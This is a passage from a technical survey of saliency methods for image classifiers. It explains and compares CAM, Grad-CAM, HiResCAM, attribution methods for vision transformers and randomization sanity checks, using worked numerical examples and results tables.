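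Later papers have misreported the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients has both. Their own result concerns rankings of features by overall importance. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and order every pair of features. "Complete" in their title refers to ordering every pair, not to a sum. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another limit for correlated features, which applies even to very simple functions, and recommends attributing the output to groups of features instead.

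To answer a specific question about a model's behavior, Bilodeau et al. recommend changing the input and running the model again. In their example, the question is whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of such cases without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works for checking a suspicion about a few pixels but not for searching a whole image.

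## Activation-based maps: CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

LRP and integrated gradients carry a score back to the pixels, while activation-based methods stop at a late convolutional layer, usually the last one. In VGG-16, each feature map in that layer is a grid of 14 × 14 values. The methods multiply each feature map by a weight, add up the results and enlarge the sum to the size of the image, which gives a smooth heat map without fine lines. They differ mainly in how they choose the weights, which determines what the map shows.

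### CAM divides the score among locations

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. It requires a network that averages each of its last feature maps over all locations, a step called global average pooling, and then computes the class score from these averages with one linear layer. Both steps are sums, so we can swap their order:

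S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i) + b = Σᵢ (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i) + b.

Here Aₖ(i) is the value of feature map k at location i, Z is the number of locations, wₖ is the class's weight for feature map k, and b is the bias. On the right-hand side, each location i has its own contribution to the score.

For example, suppose two feature maps cover two locations, with values (4, 0) and weight 2 for the first map and values (2, 2) and weight −1 for the second. Both maps average 2, so the score is 2·2 − 1·2 = 2. The left location contributes (2·4 − 1·2)/2 = 3 and the right one contributes (2·0 − 1·2)/2 = −1. These contributions also sum to 2.

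CAM is therefore an attribution method. Apart from the bias, it satisfies completeness relative to a baseline of all-zero feature maps. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. They had to replace the fully connected layers of networks such as VGG-16 and retrain the networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

The picture users see no longer has this property, because programs usually set negative values to zero and divide by the largest value. For example, (3, −1) becomes (1, 0). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* objects that the rescaled values are hard to explain. Rescaling also makes a class with tiny contributions look as strongly supported as one with large contributions.

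### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to convolutional networks with any kind of head, meaning the layers after the chosen feature maps. They replaced CAM's weights with averaged gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i), map(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i)).

In a network with the structure CAM requires, such as a ResNet, the derivative is the same at every location of a feature map, so averaging the derivatives doesn't change them. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM map up to a constant factor, which rescaling removes. In other networks, the derivatives can differ between locations, and averaging discards those differences.

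Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each activation by its own derivative instead:

map(i) = Σₖ Aₖ(i) · ∂S/∂Aₖ(i).

A feature map with activations (1, 2) and a linear head with weights (3, −1) give a score of 3·1 − 1·2 = 1. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own weight and gives (3, −2), which sums to the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives (1, 2), so its brightest location is the one that lowered the score. The table shows both maps for other weights, before either method removes negative values.

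| Weights of the head | Score | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 1 | (3, −2) | (1, 2) |
| (−1, 3) | 5 | (−1, 6) | (1, 2) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | (1.5, 3) |
| (−3, 3) | 3 | (−3, 6) | (0, 0) |

Swapping the weights exchanges the roles of the two locations but leaves the Grad-CAM map unchanged. With the weights (3, 0), Grad-CAM marks the right location as the most important, even though it has no effect on the head's output.

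Grad-CAM doesn't fit any of the three families. The weight αₖ is a kind of sensitivity, because it is proportional to how much the score would change if feature map k rose by the same small amount everywhere. Multiplying by the activations then shows where that feature is present. A bright region therefore contains features that would raise the class score if they became stronger across the whole image, but this doesn't show that the region itself raised the score. Bau (2024) notes in *Salience Maps* that averaging the gradients has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it works well in practice.

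Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU because they wanted the map to show only positive influence on the class, and they found that localization got worse without it. To show evidence against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradients. Reversing the sign doesn't recover the information lost by averaging the gradients. With the weights (3, −1), the reversed map is (−1, −2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), even though the right location lowered the score by 2.

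HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to feature maps instead of pixels. If the head is a single linear layer, it gives an exact attribution, again apart from the bias. With several layers, it has the usual problems of gradient times input, so the map may not sum to the score. Draelos and Carin limit their guarantee to networks that end in one fully connected layer, which excludes the standard VGG-16.

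Comparing the methods required modifying a ResNet and a DenseNet to remove global average pooling. HiResCAM's reported distance from the locations the model used is always zero, but this follows from the mathematics and isn't a separate experimental finding. The study of how people see the maps is more informative. Workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced each map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% for the modified ResNet. Grad-CAM maps can therefore look more convincing than HiResCAM maps even though they describe the model's computation less accurately.

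### Highlighting what the network cannot see

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested this weakness on a network that provably ignores part of the image. They trained a version of VGG-16 with the weights from the lowest nine rows of its 14 × 14 feature maps fixed at zero, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

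They then made two sets of 100 images, each showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. The table gives the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of the map's values in the invisible part as a percentage of the L2 norm of the whole map.

| Method | How it weights the activations | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each feature map | 22.7% | 21.6% |
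| Score-CAM | Score of the image after masking it with each feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score after setting each feature map to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each location | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, so noisy gradients can't be why they highlight the invisible animal. Like Grad-CAM, they give each feature map a single weight. If a feature map detects fur and the visible animal's fur raises the score, they highlight the invisible animal's fur too.

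Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that this happens in a small random network with one convolutional layer and a linear head that doesn't use the lower half of the feature maps. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, including in the unused half. The theorem applies only to untrained networks, but the experiment shows the same effect after training.

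### What enlarging the map assumes

Enlarging a 14 × 14 map to 224 × 224 pixels places each value over a block of about 16 × 16 pixels. This assumes that a neuron in a late layer mainly responds to the pixels beneath its position. However, the neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, is usually much larger than the block. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that training doesn't teach the network to keep information in place, because the training loss depends only on the class scores, which combine all locations.

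An exact attribution to locations in the last layer can still be wrong about pixels, as HiResCAM's result on the restricted VGG-16 shows. HiResCAM correctly gave the invisible part of the image zero, but its enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, even though only the bottom 24% was invisible. Pixels in the strip between could affect the score through the receptive fields of neurons above it.

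The assumption still holds better than the full size of the receptive field suggests. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that central pixels influence a neuron most because they have more paths to it. In one dimension, after two layers of filters three pixels wide, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. With more layers, the pattern approaches a bell curve. After 20 such layers with equal weights, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 15.

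Measurements on trained networks support this. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) covered small parts of images and recorded how each neuron's activation changed. The regions that affected a neuron's activation were much smaller than its theoretical receptive field, especially in later layers.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore proposes spreading each value over the pixels as a bell curve instead of ordinary interpolation. This is more realistic, but a fixed curve is still an approximation, since which pixels influence a neuron also depends on the image. Some networks don't have bell-shaped receptive fields. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes CAM maps with a checkerboard pattern for DeepLab, a network whose filters skip pixels at regular intervals.

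### Why the choice of layer matters

An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Grad-CAM works poorly there. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to averaging the gradient over locations. An early feature map might respond equally to fur on a cat and on a dog, with activations (1, 1). If the gradient of the cat score at those two locations is (2, −1), multiplying location by location gives (2, −1), which separates the animals. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.5, and gives (0.5, 0.5). Later feature maps respond more selectively to particular classes, so their activations can separate the animals even when the gradient is averaged.

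They tested this by checking whether the brightest point of a class's map fell on an object of that class. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did best at the last convolutional layer. At most layers it did worse than always pointing at the center of the image, which succeeds 69.6% of the time.

They also combined maps from several layers. The table compares Grad-CAM with the product of gradient and activation, which is HiResCAM without the ReLU.

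| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, combined | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 90.5% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Gradient times activation | 90.2% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

The methods perform almost equally well at their best layers. Adding other layers helps the method that keeps the separate gradients and hurts Grad-CAM on VGG-16. The test measures only whether a map locates the object, so it can't show which map better describes the network's computation.

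Moving to earlier layers has a drawback for HiResCAM too, because more of the network becomes part of the head and the conditions for an exact attribution no longer hold. Applied to the pixels themselves, HiResCAM is the same as gradient times input and is just as noisy.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Guided Grad-CAM to combine Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the class with the sharp detail of Guided Backprop. The method enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backprop map.

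Suppose three neighboring pixels have Guided Backprop values of 5, 0 and 2. If Grad-CAM gives their region 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the products are (4, 0, 1.6) and (0.5, 0, 0.2). The dog map is dimmer but has the same pattern. In practice, the patterns match only approximately, because Grad-CAM values vary smoothly across the region and Guided Backprop changes very slightly with the class.

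In a photograph of a tiger cat, Guided Grad-CAM shows the animal's stripes and pointed ears, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as important features for the class. The map supports a weaker conclusion, that the region around the cat contains features associated with the class and that edges of the stripes get through the convolutional layers. It doesn't show that the stripes mattered more than the ears, or that the network used either. The fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which largely copies the image, and multiplying it by the coarse Grad-CAM map adds no information about individual stripes.

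The coarse map helps people identify the class. In one experiment, 43 workers saw maps of images containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each map showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backprop. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the improvement is substantial but the result is still modest.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a hybrid map by an approximate copy of the image. The resulting values are not derivatives (sensitivity), parts of the image (signal) or shares of the score (attribution), so the method belongs to none of the three families.

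### How faithful is Grad-CAM in practice?

Grad-CAM can still help users find real faults in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, and the maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on more balanced images rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement was much better evidence of the fault than the maps were.

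The Grad-CAM paper also compared maps with how much the score changed when patches of the image were covered. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these changes was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backprop. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but its correlation was still weak.

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method based on learned visual concepts, to 90 versions of three network architectures. One measure, Faithfulness Correlation, showed no consistent relationship with the networks' accuracy. Explanations were generally more faithful for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt than for VGG-16. For Grad-CAM, this may be partly because averaging the gradients loses no information at the last layer of ResNet-50 but can lose a lot in VGG-16.

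Some researchers train networks to produce Grad-CAM maps that localize objects better. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that agreement with an object's outline is not the same as faithfulness. If a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks, even though this would count as poor localization.

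*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested saliency methods on breast MRI scans by removing the highlighted regions and measuring the effect on the output. Grad-CAM did best overall, but the ranking of methods changed substantially with the way the removed regions were replaced. Comparing results from different papers is even harder because the papers often use different layers, thresholds and replacement values, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out.

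Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, object that the usual maps add up every feature map, whether or not it is needed for the prediction. They look for a minimal set of feature maps that preserves the predicted class when all the others are set to zero. Minimal here means that removing any one map from the set would change the prediction. For networks with global average pooling and one linear layer, they test each feature map only once, because the contributions are independent.

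This shortcut doesn't guarantee a minimal set. Suppose three feature maps contribute 2, 2 and −3 to a class's lead over its only rival. Removing either positive map loses the lead, so the test keeps both and discards the third. The lead is then 4, and either remaining map would keep the class ahead on its own.

DD-CAM did best in 15 of 18 faithfulness comparisons across eight ImageNet models. Its map shows a set of features that is enough for the model to predict the class, whereas CAM divides up the class score. The set can leave out a feature map that contributes heavily to the score if other feature maps make it unnecessary.

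## The three families in vision transformers

The CAM methods were designed for convolutional feature maps, but many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which use little or no convolution. ViT-B/16, a standard example, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide, and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a list of numbers called a token. It then adds a learned code for the patch's position to each token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others, and the network computes the class scores from it at the end.

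In between, attention layers mix the tokens. Each token receives a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens, and the weights depend on the image. To find the weights, the network computes a query from the receiving token and a key from every token, multiplies the query by each key, and applies a softmax. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, shifts and rescales the numbers in each token to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Instead of ReLUs, the network uses GELU, a smooth function that multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, which grows with the input.

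### Gradients and the patch grid

A vision transformer's class score still has a derivative with respect to every pixel, so gradient maps need no new rules. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) used plain gradients to compare a transformer with a ResNet, because it was unclear whether other methods designed for convolutional networks would suit transformers.

The maps do look different. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports a visible patchwork in gradient-based maps from ViT-B/16 and traces it to the step that turns patches into tokens. Suppose a row of four pixels is divided into two patches, and each patch becomes a token with a single value, 2a + b, where a and b are its pixels. If the derivatives of the score with respect to the two tokens are 3 and −1, the pixel gradients are (6, 3, −2, −1). Both patches show the same 2:1 pattern, with a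 jump at the boundary. Real tokens contain hundreds of numbers, so the patterns vary more, but each is still a weighted sum of the same filters.

The grid is therefore a correct part of the sensitivity, even if it carries little information about the object. SmoothGrad doesn't reliably remove it, because adding noise doesn't move the patch boundaries. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports that grid artifacts remain in SmoothGrad maps.

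### No established signal method

DeconvNet and Guided Backprop change the backward pass at ReLUs, and DeconvNet also needs pooling switches to produce recognizable pictures. ViT-B/16 has neither ReLUs nor pooling switches, so both methods return the plain gradient if we apply their ReLU rules unchanged. We could block negative backward values at the GELUs instead, but a GELU has no clear off state to select the filters that resemble the image.

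PatternNet might be easier to adapt because it estimates patterns from data. But attention weights change from image to image, so a single pattern for a neuron would average over images in which the neuron received information from different patches.

No signal method is established for vision transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods, none of them signal methods, on eight networks, seven of which are transformers or hybrids.

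Attention maps computed by attention rollout show how tokens mix, which is neither the signal nor an attribution. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the part of each token that bypasses the attention layer. It then multiplies the results across layers to find how much each patch contributes to the class token. This calculation never uses a class score, so the map is the same for "cat" and "dog". If the class token's attention weight is 0.8 for a patch that lowers the cat score and 0.2 for one that raises it, rollout ranks the first patch higher.

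### Why the attributions no longer sum to the score

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input sums to the class score. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that LayerNorm and attention break this property.

LayerNorm nearly cancels the total. Suppose a token is (3, 3, 1, 1). Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so LayerNorm returns (1, 1, −1, −1). If the score is twice the first of these numbers, it equals 2. But gradient times input gives (3, −3, 0, 0), which sums to 0. The reason is that doubling the token would also double its standard deviation and leave the output unchanged. In general,

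Σ R(before) = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) · Σ R(after),

where R is the relevance, Var is the variance of the token's numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the total remains.

Attention can have the opposite effect. Suppose two tokens are the numbers 2 and 0, which also serve as their keys and values, and the query is 0.693. The products of query and key are 1.386 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 0.8·2 + 0.2·0 = 1.6. Gradient times input gives a total of about 2.49, because it includes 1.6 from the values and about 0.44 each from the keys and the query, which affect the weights.

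GELU also adds to the total. At an input of 1, its output is 0.84 but its slope is 1.08, so gradient times input gives 1.08.

Integrated gradients remains complete in theory, because its proof doesn't require ReLUs, but the approximation can be poor in practice. Between an all-zero baseline and the image, the inputs differ only in scale. If LayerNorm acted directly on the pixels, nearly all the change in its output would therefore occur in a tiny stretch next to the baseline, which evenly spaced points would miss. Position codes and biases make this less extreme in real transformers, but *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) found that with 50 steps the sum missed its target by 8.5 on average on a large vision transformer.

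### Holding attention and normalization fixed

Ali et al. treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input. In the LayerNorm example, this gives (4.5, −1.5, −0.5, −0.5), which sums to the score of 2. In the attention example, the whole 1.6 goes to the first token through its value, and the query gets zero.

The result explains the output given where the network attended, but not why it attended there. Suppose the class token picks up information about water in an early layer, and this makes its query match a patch containing a beak. The map credits the beak for its contribution but gives the water no credit for directing attention to the beak, even if covering the water would send the attention elsewhere.

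Ali et al. tested their rules on text, molecules and handwritten digits represented as graphs, but not on a standard vision transformer. In one test, they started with an empty sentence, added words in order of relevance, and tracked the probability of the correct class. On movie reviews, the area under the resulting probability curve was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with only attention fixed, 0.907 with only LayerNorm fixed and 0.908 with both. Most of the improvement came from fixing LayerNorm. On the digits, the area rose only slightly, from 0.942 to 0.948.

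### Passing relevance through the softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also gives relevance to the attention weights. Where the network multiplies a weight by a value, each factor gets half the relevance. The weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The water in the example can now receive credit for directing attention to the beak.

If we split a product's relevance equally between its two factors, the result depends on how the network groups the multiplications. Suppose three factors a, b and c multiply to 12. If the network computes (a·b)·c, the relevances are 3, 3 and 6. If it computes a·(b·c), they are 6, 3 and 3. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rules for products violate implementation invariance in this sense. Treating one factor as constant isn't neutral either, because the result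 depends on which factor we choose. AttnLRP therefore handles attention, but only by adopting a convention for how much credit the attention weights deserve.

Another gap is the handling of position codes. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore them, which breaks conservation and loses any relevance that belongs to a patch's position. A pixel map has no obvious place to show this relevance, since the position code isn't part of the image.

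### LibraGrad

Mehri et al. generalize the problem. If two quantities each have a complete attribution that includes biases, the ordinary gradient counts their product twice and gives their quotient a total of zero. Their method, LibraGrad, corrects the backward pass wherever this happens. It holds attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor fixed, as Ali et al. do, and also GELU's factor. In some newer networks, which multiply the outputs of two parallel branches, it halves each branch's gradient.

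With these changes, FullGrad's values for inputs and biases sum exactly to the class score. This follows from the mathematics, so the measured error of 0.0 on all seven models only confirms that the code works.

To test faithfulness, Mehri et al. removed parts of 1,000 ImageNet images, most relevant first, and measured how much a ViT-B model's predictions deteriorated. Higher scores are better, and removing parts in random order scored 26.5.

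| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| HiResCAM | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |

AttnLRP scored 38.5 and the method of Ali et al. scored 33.3. FullGrad+ adds up gradient times input at every layer, which counts the same score many times, so its large gain isn't simply a result of restoring completeness. Gradient times input, which comes closest to dividing the score among the pixels, improved by only about four points.

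The LayerNorm correction also mattered most in another model, EVA2-S, when corrections were removed one at a time. Removing it lowered the score from 71.7 to 49.9, while removing the attention correction lowered it to 65.2 and removing the activation correction barely changed it. Removing both the LayerNorm and attention corrections gave 61.2, higher than the score after removing the LayerNorm correction alone, so the corrections interact.

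Mehri et al.'s tables contain exceptions to the improvement they describe as universal. For example, LibraGrad lowered the score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6 on a set of X-rays. LibraGrad gives the attention weights no relevance, so it also leaves open the same question as Ali et al.'s method.

### DAVE

Wróbel et al. start from a similar idea. They write a layer as F(X) = L(X)·X + B, where L(X) is the linear operation that the layer applies to this particular input and B is a bias. The derivative then has two parts:

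derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L)·X.

The first part, the effective transformation, is the operation the layer applies to its input. The second part, the operator variation, is how that operation would change if the input changed. In the attention example, the first part accounts for 1.6 and the second for the other 0.89. DAVE drops the second part, so its result no longer measures sensitivity.

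The remaining map still shows the patch grid. To remove it, DAVE:

1. rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20° and adds a little noise;
2. computes the effective transformation for this copy and rotates it back;
3. averages the results for 50 copies and multiplies the average by the original image.

Rotating the image moves the object but not the grid. After the results are rotated back, the object lines up across the copies and the grid doesn't, so averaging suppresses the grid.

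Wróbel et al. acknowledge that the grid patterns contribute to the model's behavior. DAVE removes them because they are similar for every image and distract from the evidence specific to the current image. That is reasonable when looking for the relevant part of an animal, but not when investigating whether a classifier depends on where patch boundaries fall. The averaging also loses exact completeness, since the averaged transformation did not produce the score. Although attention can differ between the rotated copies, DAVE holds it fixed within each copy, so the water still gets no credit for its effect on attention.

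On ViT-B/16, DAVE's highest value fell inside the marked object for 60.2% of the images, compared with 58.4% for AttnLRP and 32.7% for gradient times input. DAVE placed 78.6% of its total value inside the object's box, slightly less than the 80.8% for an older LRP method for transformers. Its lead over AttnLRP on the first measure was much larger on DeiT-III, a transformer trained with a different recipe, where it scored 65.8% against 53.8%.

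### Which method does best on ViT-B/16?

Which method does best depends on the test. *Playing the Network Backward* compared methods on 565 ImageNet images with pixel-accurate outlines, after tuning each method's settings for localization on separate images. The share of relevance inside the object was 0.411 for the gradient, 0.517 for SmoothGrad and 0.644 for AttnLRP. A version of the game-based rules reached 0.711, higher than every other method, including DAVE. But in a test that removed pixels in order of relevance, AttnLRP did best and the game-based version did worse than SmoothGrad.

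After the same study randomized the network's weights, maps from the αβ rule kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps, the highest of any method. Even with LRP adapted to attention, the rule's maps evidently still depend only weakly on what the network has learned.

Nishankar et al. found that rankings of saliency methods on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. CAM-based methods had the best localization scores on most of the transformers when the test used boxes around the objects. Tests with pixel-level outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the box test being too easy. Attention rollout's maps stayed stable under small changes to the image but located objects poorly.

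*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network to produce the maps. The method, AHA, directly optimizes two common test scores. Deletion removes the highest-ranked regions first and tracks the class probability, which should fall quickly. Insertion adds those regions first to a blank image, and the probability should rise quickly. Both scores depend on sorting the regions, which has no useful gradient, so AHA replaces the sorting with a smooth approximation during training. It can also refine the map for an image by training for a few more steps on that image.

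Schinagl et al. tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaging over three ways of blanking out regions. The table shows the results for the predicted class. TIS measures the effect of removing sets of patches, and MDA optimizes the test scores separately for each image.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
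| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

AHA is fast once trained, but training takes about 4.5 hours on four GPUs for each classifier. We expect it to do well on the scores it was trained on. It also came first on a removal test that fills the gaps more carefully, but that test is similar. All these scores measure how well a method finds regions whose removal changes the prediction. They don't test whether the values divide up the class score, which AHA's values aren't meant to do, since only their order matters.

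Without refinement, AHA's second network receives only the image and the class, not the classifier's computation. Schinagl et al. showed the consequence by retraining a ViT-B/16 with a small white circle added to every photograph of sunglasses. The retrained classifier recognized every pair of sunglasses marked with the circle. AHA had been trained on the original classifier, and its map highlighted the usual features of sunglasses but not the circle. As they refined the map with the retrained classifier for up to five steps, it shifted toward the circle.

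Schinagl et al. also report that a network trained to explain one transformer works fairly well for another. They consider this an advantage, and it is convenient for finding evidence that most good classifiers share. It also means the network can get a good deletion score by learning what objects look like, which is little help in finding a flaw specific to one classifier.

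## Which tests are fair to which family

AHA had one of the best deletion scores in its comparison, but its unrefined map missed the white circle that the retrained classifier relied on. Such conflicts are common because the tests measure different things. Most tests are also suited to only one of the three questions, so a method can score badly simply because it addresses another.

### Randomizing what the network has learned

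A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output. Sixt and colleagues later used the same randomization test. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized single layers while keeping the rest. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. The input invariance test instead changes the encoding of the image but keeps the predictions the same.

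They compared maps using rank correlation (with and without the signs of the values), SSIM, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions. The table shows the results as they randomized Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, from the output down.

| Method | Reported effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible |
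| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | No change |

The object stays visible in the second group because these methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels of a handwritten digit have the values (0, 0, 5, 4), where 0 is the background. With the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 5, −4). With a random gradient of (−1, −1, −1, 1), it gives (0, 0, −5, 4). The absolute values are identical, so the change can be detected only by comparing the maps with their signs kept.

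The test with shuffled labels gave similar results. The gradient changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still assigned positive values to most of a handwritten 0. Integrated gradients also kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. The edge detector's output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. Edges can appear even in a plain gradient, as in a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge.

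The result for Guided Backprop was partly wrong. Sixt and colleagues got different maps and confirmed a bug in the original code, which had kept the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were random. In the corrected maps, Guided Backprop is still insensitive to the last layer but not to the early ones. This agrees with Nie et al.'s finding that random early layers blur the map.

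They also noticed that randomizing the last layer sometimes reverses the sign of a whole LRP or Deep Taylor map. A signed correlation would then fall from 1 to −1, even though the map is otherwise unchanged. They therefore compared each map with both the original and its negative and kept the higher similarity.

### Does the task cause the failure?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map highlights the digit. If a random network's map highlights it too, the similarity is not evidence against the method.

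They built tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name what was added, both with 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

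The gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the relevant object in these tasks. Before fine-tuning, or with random weights, the maps for the photographs highlighted both objects. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

That conclusion is too broad. The experiments show that Guided Backprop depends on training, but training can make the convolutional layers filter out an object that never matters. To find out whether the map depends on the class, we would need to keep those layers and change only the last ones, which these experiments didn't do. The evidence is also example pictures rather than measurements over many images.

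### Noise passes easily

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a useless method can get an excellent score. One factor in SSIM is

(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C),

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the covariance is 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. If a method returns fresh random numbers each time, the expected covariance is 0 and the factor is about 0.005, so the map seems to depend strongly on the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in any ranking by SSIM.

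When we randomize the upper layers, a faithful map shouldn't change completely, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no upper layer can make it affect the output. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations, one group ten times as strong as the other, and we draw its weights at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. When the strong group contributes positively, the weak group outweighs it at most about 3% of the time.

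When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, the LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and largely ignored grass and water. In a ResNet, information can bypass a randomized layer through a skip connection. When they randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

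Most of the paper's authors helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the randomization test, but their arguments still hold. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

Used this way, the test can still rule out some uses of a method. Suppose a programming error has swapped the output weights for "wolf" and "husky". A map that stays the same when those weights are randomized can't reveal the error. This is true even if strong activations explain why the map stays the same, because the output weights determine which activations count toward which class.

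How much the map should change depends on the family. Gradients can change at every pixel. An attribution must sum to the new score difference, but pixels equal to the baseline stay at zero. For signal methods, a small change may be correct, because many neurons can respond to the only object in a photograph. Sixt and colleagues acknowledged that convergence to a single signal direction might even be desirable for PatternNet.

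### Removing pixels measures attribution

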